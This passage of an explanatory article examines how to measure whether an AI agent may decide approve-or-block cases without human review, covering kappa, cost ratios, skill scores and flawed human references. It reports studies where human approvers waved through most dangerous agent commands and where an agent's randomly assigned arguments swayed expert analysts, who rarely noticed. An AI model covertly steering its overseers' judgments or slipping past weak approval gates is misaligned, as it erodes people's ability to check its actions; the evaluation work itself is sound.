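Agent A is a counterexample. If all 1,000 human decisions are known to be correct, its 95% agreement rate measures its accuracy, but it still reaches that rate with a trivial policy.

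Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because it has a built-in correction for chance. An agent that blocks at random has about the same catch rate and false-block rate, so its J is about 0 and its balanced accuracy is about 0.5, however often it blocks. Opitz, who calls the metric macro recall, lists chance correction among its properties.

Opitz also shows that kappa equals J if the analyst reweights the cases so that both actions are equally common. For Agent B, this means counting the 50 blocked cases as 500 and the 950 approved ones as 500. Raw agreement becomes 0.879, chance agreement becomes 0.5, and kappa is 0.379/0.5, or 0.76. Collot and colleagues are therefore recommending a rescaled kappa for a balanced stream.

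Their complaint that kappa changes with the base rate is still fair. They are also right that someone with reliable reference answers can count each kind of error without estimating how many agreements were due to chance. At a gate, though, the reference is usually a human decision, which may be wrong.

### What the mistakes cost

Suppose one missed block does as much harm as c needless ones. Measured in needless blocks, the total harm from an agent's mistakes is the number of needless blocks plus c times the number of missed blocks.

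| | Total cost | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 5 | c = 20 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50c | 25 | 50 | 250 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Agent B | 10c + 40 | 45 | 50 | 90 | 240 | 1,040 |
| Agent C | 40c + 10 | 30 | 50 | 210 | 810 | 4,010 |
| Always block | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

Agent B costs less than Agents A and C exactly when c is greater than 1. At c = 1, the ratio implicit in raw agreement, the three agents tie. An organisation that considers a missed block even slightly worse should prefer Agent B, and doesn't need an exact value of c.

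Other choices do require at least a rough value of c. The agent that catches 30 cases and never blocks needlessly has a total cost of 20c, so Agent B has the lower total cost only when c is above 4. When c is below 4, MCC ranks the two agents correctly and J doesn't. Among Collot and colleagues' judges, the first makes 16 fewer misses and 64 more false alarms than the second, so it is also better only when c is above 4.

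The last row of the table matters most for autonomy. If blocking means sending the case to a person, an agent that always blocks leaves people deciding everything, as they did before. Agent B improves on that only if 10c + 40 is below 950, so c must be below 91. The limit is 23.5 for Agent C and 19 for Agent A. If a needless block takes two minutes of a clerk's time and a missed one leads to a £30 refund, c might be about 30, and Agent B is worth using. If a missed block could delete a production database, c is probably in the thousands, and people should keep deciding, even though Agent B is easily the best of the three.

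Medicine has used this kind of calculation for longer. Van Calster and colleagues apply it to a model that estimates, before surgery, whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Treating a 10% risk as enough for advanced surgery implies that missing a cancer is 9 times as bad as operating too extensively on a benign tumour. Among 894 women, the model missed 20 of 434 cancers and flagged 164 benign tumours, for a cost of 20 × 9 + 164 = 344. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have cost 460, and giving it to none would have cost 3,906. The model was therefore useful, but its cost was only a quarter lower than that of advanced surgery for everyone.

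Clinicians from different countries disagreed about the ratio c. The risk thresholds they considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%, which corresponds to values of c from 19 down to 1.5. An organisation should expect similar disagreement among its own staff and check whether its decision about an agent holds across the whole range.

Using balanced accuracy means accepting its built-in cost ratio. It treats missing every block the human made as just as bad as blocking everything the human approved. On the invented stream, 50 missed blocks therefore count as much as 950 needless ones, so c is 19. In general, c is (1 − h)/h. *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems* (2014) likewise finds that the implied cost of a miss grows without limit as the rare class's share approaches zero.

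On Claude Code's data, balanced accuracy would imply a c of about 32 for permission prompts and 1.6 for plans, only because users reject plans far more often. But a dangerous command does the same damage however many harmless ones surround it. Van Calster and colleagues advise against tuning a model to maximise J, because sensitivity and specificity are almost never equally important in medicine. J is useful for describing an agent because it doesn't depend on the base rate, but that is a poor reason to use J to decide whether the agent should act.

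### Turning a cost ratio into limits on error rates

Writing m for the miss rate and f for the false-block rate, the average cost per case is

chm + (1 − h)f

Always approving costs ch per case, and always blocking costs 1 − h. Ferrer divides an agent's cost by the lower of these two costs. A score above 1 means the organisation would do better with a trivial policy. At c = 20, Agent B scores 0.25, Agent C 0.85 and Agent A 1.05. Van Calster and colleagues use net benefit, which contains the same information but has no fixed value at which an agent becomes useless.

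An organisation can turn this score into limits on the two error rates. Suppose c is 20 and the organisation will accept a score of at most 0.3. On the invented stream, ch is 1 and always blocking is the cheaper trivial policy, at 0.95 per case. The agent's cost must then be no more than 0.3 × 0.95, or

m + 0.95f ≤ 0.285

When people block 1% of cases, always approving costs 0.2 per case, which is less than always blocking, and the condition becomes 0.2m + 0.99f ≤ 0.06. This sets the highest acceptable false-block rate, f, for each miss rate, m.

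| Miss rate | Highest false-block rate, human blocks 5% | Highest false-block rate, human blocks 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

An agent that misses more than 28.5% of the human's blocks cannot pass on the 5% stream, however few needless blocks it makes. Agent B passes there easily. An agent with Agent B's 20% miss rate and a 4% false-block rate would fail on the 1% stream, where misses are rare enough that its needless blocks offset much of what it saves. Kappa was lower on the 1% stream than on the 5% stream for a similar reason, but here the organisation can see the costs behind the result and relax the limit if it wants to.

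The gate can apply the inequality directly or use one row of the table as two fixed limits, such as a miss rate of at most 20% and a false-block rate of at most 8.9%. Fixed limits are easier to explain and audit, but they reject some good agents. An agent that misses 5% of the human's blocks and wrongly blocks 15% of the other cases would fail the false-block limit, even though it has a lower cost than Agent B at c = 20.

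Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed minimums such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the trade-off such a rule implies depends on the specificity and the base rate. This objection is strong against limits chosen because they sounded strict, but weaker against limits calculated from a stated cost ratio and base rate, provided that the organisation recalculates them when either changes.

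A single value of c also treats all missed blocks as about equally harmful. If Agent B's ten misses are the ten largest refunds, the calculation will understate the damage. If each case has an amount, the organisation should add up the money actually lost instead of multiplying the number of misses by an average.

### Every measure for the three agents

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
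| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| False-block rate | 0% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Precision of blocks | undefined | 50% | 50% |
| Share of approvals the human would have blocked | 5.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Specific agreement on blocks (F1) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Specific agreement on approvals | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average of the two specific agreements | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
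| Youden's J | 0 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 by convention | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Scott's pi | −0.03 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.03 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Aickin's alpha | no definite value | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
| Bangdiwala's B-statistic | 0.950 | 0.945 | 0.948 |
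| Cost of mistakes, in needless blocks | 50c | 10c + 40 | 40c + 10 |

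## Easy cases and comparison with simple rules

Every measure so far is calculated from a single two-by-two table of all the cases in the stream. The table doesn't show how hard each decision was, so none of these measures can account for difficulty. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected when one answer is common, but not for agreement that comes from easy cases.

### One score for two queues

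Suppose a company sorts 1,000 refund requests into two queues of 500. The first holds requests from long-standing customers, and people block 5% of those requests. The second holds requests from accounts that a fraud filter has flagged, and people block 95%. An agent reads only the name of the queue, then approves everything in the first and blocks everything in the second.

| | Both block | Only agent blocks | Only human blocks | Both approve | Raw agreement | Kappa |
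|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing customers | 0 | 0 | 25 | 475 | 95% | 0 |
| Flagged accounts | 475 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Both queues together | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 95% | 0.90 |

Within each queue, the agent gives the same answer to every case, so kappa is 0. In the combined table, the agent and the human each block half of the cases, so chance agreement is 0.5. Observed agreement is 0.95, which makes kappa (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.90. AC1, Youden's J and the Matthews correlation are also 0.90, so switching to one of them doesn't fix the problem.

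The agent does use the fact that people usually block flagged accounts, but the company already knew this because its own filter sorted the accounts.

Weather forecasters face the same problem when they combine places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands where nobody can predict the weather, so each day's forecast is a random draw from the island's usual temperatures. They simulated 40,000 days on each island and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would be above zero. Three standard scores should have been zero, but with the islands combined, they rose as one island became warmer and the other colder, until the random forecasts looked almost perfect.

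Hamill and Juras also found a large effect in real forecasts. Using January and February data for the United States from 1979 to 2003, they scored forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day. The score for the whole country was about 0.415, equivalent to a kappa of 0.59. When they grouped places by how often such rain fell and averaged the groups' scores, the average was about 0.28. The countrywide score was higher because it gave forecasts credit for reflecting that some places are wetter, and gave more weight to wet places, where the forecasts were better. They note that combining unlike groups can also lower a score, though in their experience it more often raises one.

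### Nine hundred obvious cases

Easy cases can inflate kappa even when the base rate is the same for easy and hard cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases are obvious and 100 are hard, and people block half of each kind. An agent matches the human decisions on every obvious case and on 50 of the hard ones, the number expected from flipping a coin. Overall, raw agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.90, but kappa on the hard cases is 0.

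This agent is more useful than the one that reads queue names, because it has decided 900 cases correctly. Its kappa can be read here as the share of cases that it doesn't guess. But a manager could easily mistake 0.90 for a measure of how well the agent would judge a difficult case. If the obvious cases are duplicate invoices that a database query could find, the score depends mostly on how many duplicates the company receives. If half of next month's cases were hard, kappa would fall to 0.50 without any change in the agent.

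*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of studies that compare language models with human experts, reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 for unaltered concepts and 0.24 for altered ones. Different base rates may explain part of this gap, but most of it would have gone unnoticed if the test set had included only a few altered concepts.

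### Replacing chance with a simple rule

An organisation can deal with both problems by comparing the agent with the best simple rule it has, instead of with chance:

skill = (agent's score − rule's score)/(1 − rule's score)

The result is 0 when the agent does as well as the rule, 1 when the agent is perfect, and negative when the rule does better. Forecasters call this a skill score. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) gives the general version, which replaces the 1 in the formula with the best possible score.

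Kappa is one member of this family. Its score is raw agreement, and its simple rule is the randomly shuffled agent, whose agreement is p_e. In meteorology, the same formula is called the Heidke skill score. The guide from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research also labels it "Cohen's k". The guide says random chance is usually not the best comparison for weather forecasts, and suggests using the long-term average or persistence (forecasting that the latest conditions will continue) instead.

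The table applies the formula to the two examples and adds an agent that does better on the hard cases.

| Agent | Raw agreement | Kappa | Simple rule | Rule's agreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the queue name | 95% | 0.90 | Most common action in each queue | 95% | 0 |
| Matches 50 of 100 hard cases | 95% | 0.90 | Decides obvious cases, guesses the rest | 95% | 0 |
| Matches 80 of 100 hard cases | 98% | 0.96 | Decides obvious cases, guesses the rest | 95% | 0.60 |

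Matching 30 more hard cases raises kappa by only 0.06, but it raises skill from 0 to 0.60.

For refunds, simple rules might include a limit on the amount, the company's existing fraud filter, or repeating the last decision for the same customer. The organisation should choose and tune the rule on earlier cases, because a rule tuned on the test cases will look better than it is. It should also score the rule with the same process as the agent. Hamill and Juras likewise recommend checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero before trusting any other result.

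Developers of AI benchmarks have sometimes not compared agents with simple rules. τ-bench tests agents on customer service tasks, some of which ask for things the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 on its medium setting passed 30% of 50 airline tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%. Relative to the 38% baseline from doing nothing, their skill was −0.13 and 0.26.

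Flaws in the benchmark caused some of that poor performance. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that excluding airline tasks with errors or ambiguities raised the share of tasks that an agent passed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. The simple rule's score also varies between streams. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), an agent that does nothing passes only 5 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks.

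### Which score to compare

Raw agreement is a poor score to use in the formula when some mistakes are worse than others. Agents A, B and C would all have a skill of 0 if raw agreement were the score and always approving were the baseline.

Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, define skill as improvement over the best naive prediction, and show that this prediction depends on both the base rate and the costs of the two errors. When performance is measured by cost instead of agreement, skill is one minus the ratio of the agent's cost to the rule's. If the rule is the trivial policy with the lowest cost, this ratio is the one Ferrer uses. If a missed block is 20 times as bad as a needless one, skill is 0.75 for Agent B, 0.15 for Agent C and −0.05 for Agent A.

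An agent has less room to improve on a better rule. Suppose blocking every request above £200 would catch 42 of the 50 cases and stop 140 others needlessly. With the same costs for each mistake, that rule costs 300 and Agent B costs 240, so the agent's skill against the rule is only 0.20. The company might reasonably prefer the rule, which is cheaper to run and easier to explain to a customer.

Briggs and Ruppert applied their measure to 63 days of rain forecasts for New York's Central Park. One-day forecasts from the National Weather Service were better than the naive prediction at most cost ratios. AccuWeather's 14-day forecasts were worse than the naive prediction at every ratio.

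Wheatcroft thinks skill scores often mislead. He argues that a perfect score may be impossible, so a skill of 0.6 could be close to the best anyone could achieve. A perfect score may also be impossible for an agent, because people sometimes decide identical cases differently. He also shows that skill scores can be biased in small samples. In his example with two equally accurate forecasting systems, a skill score based on squared errors averages −0.25 when calculated from ten forecasts and −0.02 when calculated from a hundred.

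An organisation can partly meet these objections by reporting the agent's and the rule's original scores beside the skill score. If a rule already matches people on 990 of 1,000 cases, three more matches add 0.3 to an agent's skill score, which can make the improvement seem larger than it is.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 were an early test of these ideas.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
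|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, less often than the 98.2% he would have achieved by never forecasting a tornado. His kappa is still 0.36, because he was right 2,708 times, while someone issuing 100 warnings at random would have been right about 2,656 times on average. Measured against never issuing a warning, which would have been right 2,752 times, his skill is −0.86.

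That comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a missed tornado is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, his forecasts were better than never giving a warning.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how other scientists responded. In September 1884 Gilbert objected that Finley had treated forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult. The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce replied in November with a paper in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a share i of the forecasts and someone else had made the rest at random.

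If the random forecaster predicts a tornado a share r of the time, the two together will give warning of i + (1 − i)r of the tornadoes. They will also raise false alarms on (1 − i)r of the other occasions. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves i, which Peirce took as the measure of success. For Finley,

i = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley's results match those of an infallible forecaster who made 52% of the forecasts and left the rest to someone guessing. Peirce used this share as his measure of skill, and it is now known as Youden's J. He also gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, which Murphy thinks may be the first mathematical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth.

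In 1888, the mathematician Myrick Doolittle calculated what is now called Cohen's kappa for Finley's forecasts and got 0.355, but he did not recommend the measure. He thought Finley was wrong to average success rates over different classes of prediction, and that correcting the average for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". This criticism is fair for the agent that reads only queue names, but it is too harsh as a general claim, because kappa does expose an agent that always approves.

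Henry Clayton raised the problem of easy cases in 1891, pointing out that forecasters succeed more often when the weather is settled. He wanted people to take this into account when judging forecasters' results. Henry Hazen had earlier distinguished the chance of a tornado on any day of the year from the chance on 50 "special days" when one was very likely. Many of Finley's 2,680 correct forecasts of "no tornado" were probably for days when nobody would have expected one.

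### Sorting cases by difficulty

To measure an agent on hard cases, an organisation has to decide which cases are hard without looking at the agent's answers. If an analyst labels every case the agent got wrong as hard, the agent will have a perfect record on the remaining cases, however poor its judgement is.

One method is to have two or more people decide each case separately and treat disagreement as a sign of difficulty. This identifies cases that are hard for people, which may not be the ones that are hard for an agent. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight people and 17 language models rated 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. It counted a judgement as hard when ratings were far from the predictions of a statistical model that allowed for the summary's overall quality and each rater's strictness.

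People and models agreed more about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) than about which judgements were hard (0.15). Using only expert raters and the seven largest models improved agreement about quality but not about difficulty. The models found it hard to judge whether a summary was faithful to its article in 75% of cases, compared with 51% for people. They found coherence hard to judge in 35% of cases, compared with 57% for people. All the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest agents. Still, an organisation should check an agent's results on cases that people found easy rather than assume they are good.

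Human decision time is easier to collect, because many systems already log it. But people also take longer when a document is long or a colleague interrupts them, so comparisons work best within one type of case and one reviewer. A quick decision may also mean the reviewer didn't read the case, which is a particular worry for permission prompts.

An organisation can use a simple rule's confidence to classify every case as easy or hard. It fits a small statistical model to earlier human decisions, using a few recorded facts such as the amount and the age of the account. Cases where the model's estimated chance of a block is near 0% or 100% count as easy, and those nearer 50% count as hard. This method will miss cases that look ordinary in those facts but are hard because of something in the customer's letter.

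Splitting cases by even one fact known in advance can show where a forecaster's advantage comes from. Briggs and Ruppert compared two sources of rain forecasts for Oklahoma City over 321 days. Measured against always forecasting a dry day, the first had a skill of 0.25 and the second 0.21. The first source's whole advantage came from days after rain, when the skills were 0.33 and 0.11. On days after dry weather, they were 0.23 and 0.25.

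### Slicing until something passes

Dividing the cases also gives a weak agent more chances to pass. Suppose the agent that guesses on the 100 hard cases fails, and someone divides those cases by region into ten groups of ten. If the pass mark is eight matches out of ten, a coin-flipping agent has a 5.5% chance of passing in any one region, but a 43% chance of passing in at least one. Dividing the same cases again by product or by day of the week gives it more chances. Someone who wants the agent to pass will probably find a group where it does, and a plausible explanation for why it does well there.

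The organisation should therefore write down its groups before seeing any results, and make each large enough to test properly. If a promising group turns up later, the agent should have to pass again on new cases from that group. Passing the test for a group should give the agent autonomy only over that group.

It can be sensible to let an agent decide only the easy cases, but the organisation must then be able to identify those cases before anyone decides them. It can use a simple rule's confidence for this, but not human disagreement or decision time, because both require people to decide the case first.

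## Whether the human decisions are a fit standard

The human decisions that serve as the right answers contain mistakes, and those mistakes limit the score that even a perfect agent can get.

### The ceiling set by human error

Suppose 500 of 10,000 cases should be blocked. The human blocks 80% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 9,500. A perfect agent blocks all 500 and no others.

| | Human blocks | Human approves | Total |
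|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect agent blocks | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Perfect agent approves | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 495 | 9,505 | 10,000 |

An agent that never makes a mistake has 98.05% raw agreement with the human. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is 0.79. A minimum kappa of 0.8 would reject this agent but pass one that copied all of the human's mistakes, which would have a kappa of 1.

The human's errors also distort the separate error rates. The perfect agent appears to miss 95 of the 495 cases the human blocked, or 19%. This rate rises as warranted blocks become rarer, because wrong blocks then make up a larger share of the human's blocks. If only 1% of cases deserved a block and the human's error rates stayed the same, the human would block 80 cases rightly and 99 wrongly. The perfect agent would appear to miss 55% of the human's blocks, and its kappa would be 0.57.

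### Agreement between people

An organisation rarely knows its staff's error rates, because it would need the right answers to calculate them. But it can ask a second person to decide a sample of the same cases separately and measure how well the two agree.

If the second person has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, the two will agree on blocking about 321 of the 10,000 cases. Each blocks 495, so their kappa is 0.63, and the second person blocks only 65% of the cases the first person blocks. An agent with a kappa of 0.65 would fall well short of a pass mark of 0.8, but it would match the first person slightly better than the second person does.

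Agreement between people also gives a rough estimate of the highest kappa a perfect agent could get. When two people have the same error rates and err independently, the Matthews correlation between them is the square of each person's correlation with the right answers. Kappa follows almost the same rule if block rates are similar. That maximum is therefore about the square root of the kappa between two people, or 0.79 when that kappa is 0.63.

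The estimate is too high when people make the same mistakes. Two clerks who follow a checklist that overlooks one kind of fraud may agree on every case and both be wrong about that fraud. Their kappa of 1 would suggest that there is no ceiling, and an agent that recognised the fraud would score lower for it. Agreement between people shows that they apply a common standard, which an agent needs if it is to learn or match their decisions, but that standard may be bad.

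### The alternative annotator test

Comparing the agent with a held-out human turns this idea into a formal test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents such a test for researchers who want a language model to replace the people who label their data. It requires at least three people who decide the same cases, and 50 to 100 cases are usually enough for its intended uses.

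The test sets one person aside and checks, for each case, whether the agent or that person agrees with more of the remaining people. A tie counts in favour of both. The test then calculates how often the agent did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the agent. The agent beats that person if its percentage is significantly higher than the person's percentage minus a margin, written ε. The analyst repeats this for each person, corrects for multiple comparisons, and passes the agent if it beats at least half of the people.

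The margin reflects how much cheaper the model is than the people. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are online crowd workers. They tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some style of prompt. Success also varied within a single task. In describing images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

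The test checks whether the agent is as good as another member of staff, which is more useful to know than whether kappa passes a fixed cut-off. But its basic form fails on skewed data. Suppose three people decide 100 cases, agree on all of them and block five. Agent A always approves, so each person beats it on the five blocked cases and ties with it on the other 95. Because ties count for both, the person's percentage is 100 and Agent A's is 95. The 5-point gap is within even the smallest recommended margin, and 100 cases are enough to make the result significant, so Agent A passes against all three people.

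Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and one of their datasets shows it. Experts rated news summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and gave a 5 for consistency in 89% of cases. Most models gave a 5 for consistency only about 30% of the time and failed. The small model Mistral-7B gave 5s about as often as the experts did and passed, although its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs.

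Their remedy is to weight each case by the inverse of how common its majority answer is, so that blocked and approved cases count equally overall. Agent A's percentage then falls to 50 while the person's stays at 100, and the agent fails at any recommended margin. But the weighting also reduces the effective sample size, by their formula, from 100 cases to 19. As with balanced accuracy, one mistake on the rarer kind of case in this stream counts as much as 19 mistakes on the common kind. An organisation that uses the test for an autonomy gate should use the weighted version, and it should choose ε based on the harm that extra mistakes would do, not the price of expert labour.

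*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same three people decide every case, which many organisations cannot meet. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of cases, takes three human decisions on each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three decisions with the agent's and recalculates alpha. By default, an agent passes if the swap raises disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error.

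Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so this test handles the always-approving agent without special weights. If the three people have the error rates in the opening example, their alpha is 0.63. Swapping in Agent A lowers it to 0.30, a clear fail, while swapping in the perfect agent raises it to 0.74. Comparing alpha before and after the swap also avoids the earlier problem, where the group's alpha was high mostly because the humans agreed with each other.

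Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. With the best prompt for each model, 95 passed, though choosing prompts this way slightly inflates the count. They recommend the test only when agreement between people is at least 0.2. That threshold seems low, because when people agree at only that level, a perfect agent would have a kappa of only about 0.45 with any one of them.

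In both tests, an agent passes by being about as good as the people in the comparison, so weak reviewers make it easier for a weak agent to pass. This limit matters more for autonomy than for labelling data. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could exploit it, and as a safeguard they ask researchers to publish how much the reviewers agree with each other. They also describe a variant for organisations that trust one expert above everyone else. The expert decides a sample of cases, and the test checks whether the agent or the ordinary reviewers come closer to the expert's decisions. A company with one senior fraud investigator and twenty clerks could use this version, provided that the investigator really is better than the clerks.

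### When the people are wrong

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which the right answers were known. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Each tester received one dangerous command to approve or block. Anthropic ran the automated check from Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

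The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6. These figures are enough to rebuild the whole table.

| | Tester blocks | Tester approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocks | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check approves | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check and the testers agree on 247 commands, or 23%. Chance agreement is 21.6%, so kappa is 0.02. Measured against the testers' decisions, the check has a false-block rate of 88%, because it stopped 800 of the 910 commands they approved. A program that approved everything would agree with the testers 86% of the time. On these cases, a gate based on raw agreement would rank a program that catches nothing above one that catches 89%.

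The low agreement comes from human failure. We can tell because Anthropic knew in advance that every command in the study deserved a block. The agreement coefficient alone could not have shown this, because when all the cases are of one kind, even accurate raters can have a kappa of about 0, as in Gwet's example.

The study contained no harmless commands, so Anthropic had to measure needless blocks on other data. Having no code of their own at risk may have made the testers careless, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Paid testers may also differ from programmers working on their own projects. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a bank's fraud team would miss a fraudulent payment. But it does show that human approval can be nearly worthless as a reference, which the 97% approval rate for real permission prompts had already given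 some reason to suspect.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Reference decisions logged late in a long shift may therefore be much worse than those the same people made in their first half hour. An organisation can limit the problem by giving reviewers short batches, and can check whether standards slip by recording each decision's place in the batch.

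Anthropic also compared outcomes in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and users in the two groups may have been doing different work. But unlike any agreement score, it does not depend on the human approvals being right.

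### Experts who followed a coin toss

If people see the agent's answer before they decide, agreement may be high because they copied it.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026), with 50 professional analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data. Each analyst used Claude Code to assess an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative and then recommended whether to expand or end it. The assessment involved four analytical choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating cost.

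Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent made the best honest case for its assigned side. According to KIberblick's German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it was instructed not to distort the data and to switch sides if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The agent's positions came from coin flips and contained no judgement, yet the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. With two options and a fair coin, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa between the agent's positions and the analysts' decisions is about 0.72, which Landis and Koch's table labels "substantial". No chance-corrected coefficient could reveal the lack of judgement, because the analysts and the agent did not decide independently, and such coefficients remove only the agreement expected from parties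 who do.

Having an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent argued against them than when it agreed. Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference. A gate that lets reviewers answer first and revise after seeing the agent's answer should therefore score the agent only against their first answers.

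Asking the reviewers whether the agent influenced them would not help much either. When they explained their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) draws the same conclusion about self-reports. An older experiment, described in the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, had a similar result without any AI. Estate agents and students valued homes after seeing asking prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and most of the estate agents did not.

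The trial was small, and according to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was 17 percentage points and could have been due to chance. More importantly, both options were defensible every time, so an analyst who followed the agent was not making a mistake. People may resist more when the agent proposes something plainly wrong. In a stream of approve-or-block decisions, the effect is probably strongest on borderline cases, where an organisation most needs an independent opinion.

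Seeing the agent's answer can also make people better at their work. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that security analysts who sorted suspicious emails with help from a Microsoft agent were 77% more accurate than a control group. But in a study of 50 mammogram readers described by The Transmitter, the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

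An organisation may therefore want staff to use the agent in their daily work but be unable to use the resulting decisions as evidence about the agent. For cases that will count towards the gate, each person should record a final decision before seeing the agent's answer. Old logs also need checking. If an earlier version of the agent was suggesting answers when people made the logged decisions, comparing the new version with the log partly measures how well it agrees with the old one.

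### Reviewing only the disagreements

Suppose an organisation has collected blind decisions and Agent B disagrees with the human on 50 of 1,000 cases. Reviewing only those 50, in case the human was wrong, takes little work but can only raise the agent's score. The review may turn some disagreements into agreements, but it leaves out the other 950 cases, some of which might become disagreements if they were reviewed too.

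The gain would occur even if the reviewer decided by coin flip and sided with Agent B in half of the disagreements of each kind. 20 of Agent B's 40 needless blocks would then count as warranted, and 5 of its 10 misses would count as correct approvals.

| | Before review | After coin-flip review |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blocks | 40 | 60 |
| Needless blocks | 40 | 20 |
| Missed blocks | 10 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 97.5% |
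| Catch rate | 80% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Agent B has moved from "moderate" to "almost perfect" without anyone learning anything about it.

Even with an infallible reviewer, the score would be misleading if the agent and the human make the same mistakes, as they may well do if the agent learned from the human's past decisions. In the earlier example, the human misses 100 of the 500 cases that deserve a block. If the agent misses 90 of those 100, along with 10 that the human caught, its true catch rate is 80%. The agent and the human disagree on only 20 of the 500 cases, and the reviewer settles all 20 correctly. Because the 90 shared misses still count as agreements, the corrected reference contains only 410 blocks. The agent matches 400 of them, for an apparent catch rate of 98%.

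Developers of medical tests call this practice discrepant resolution, and the FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests advises against using it to calculate agreement.

### Blind panels and a sample of agreements

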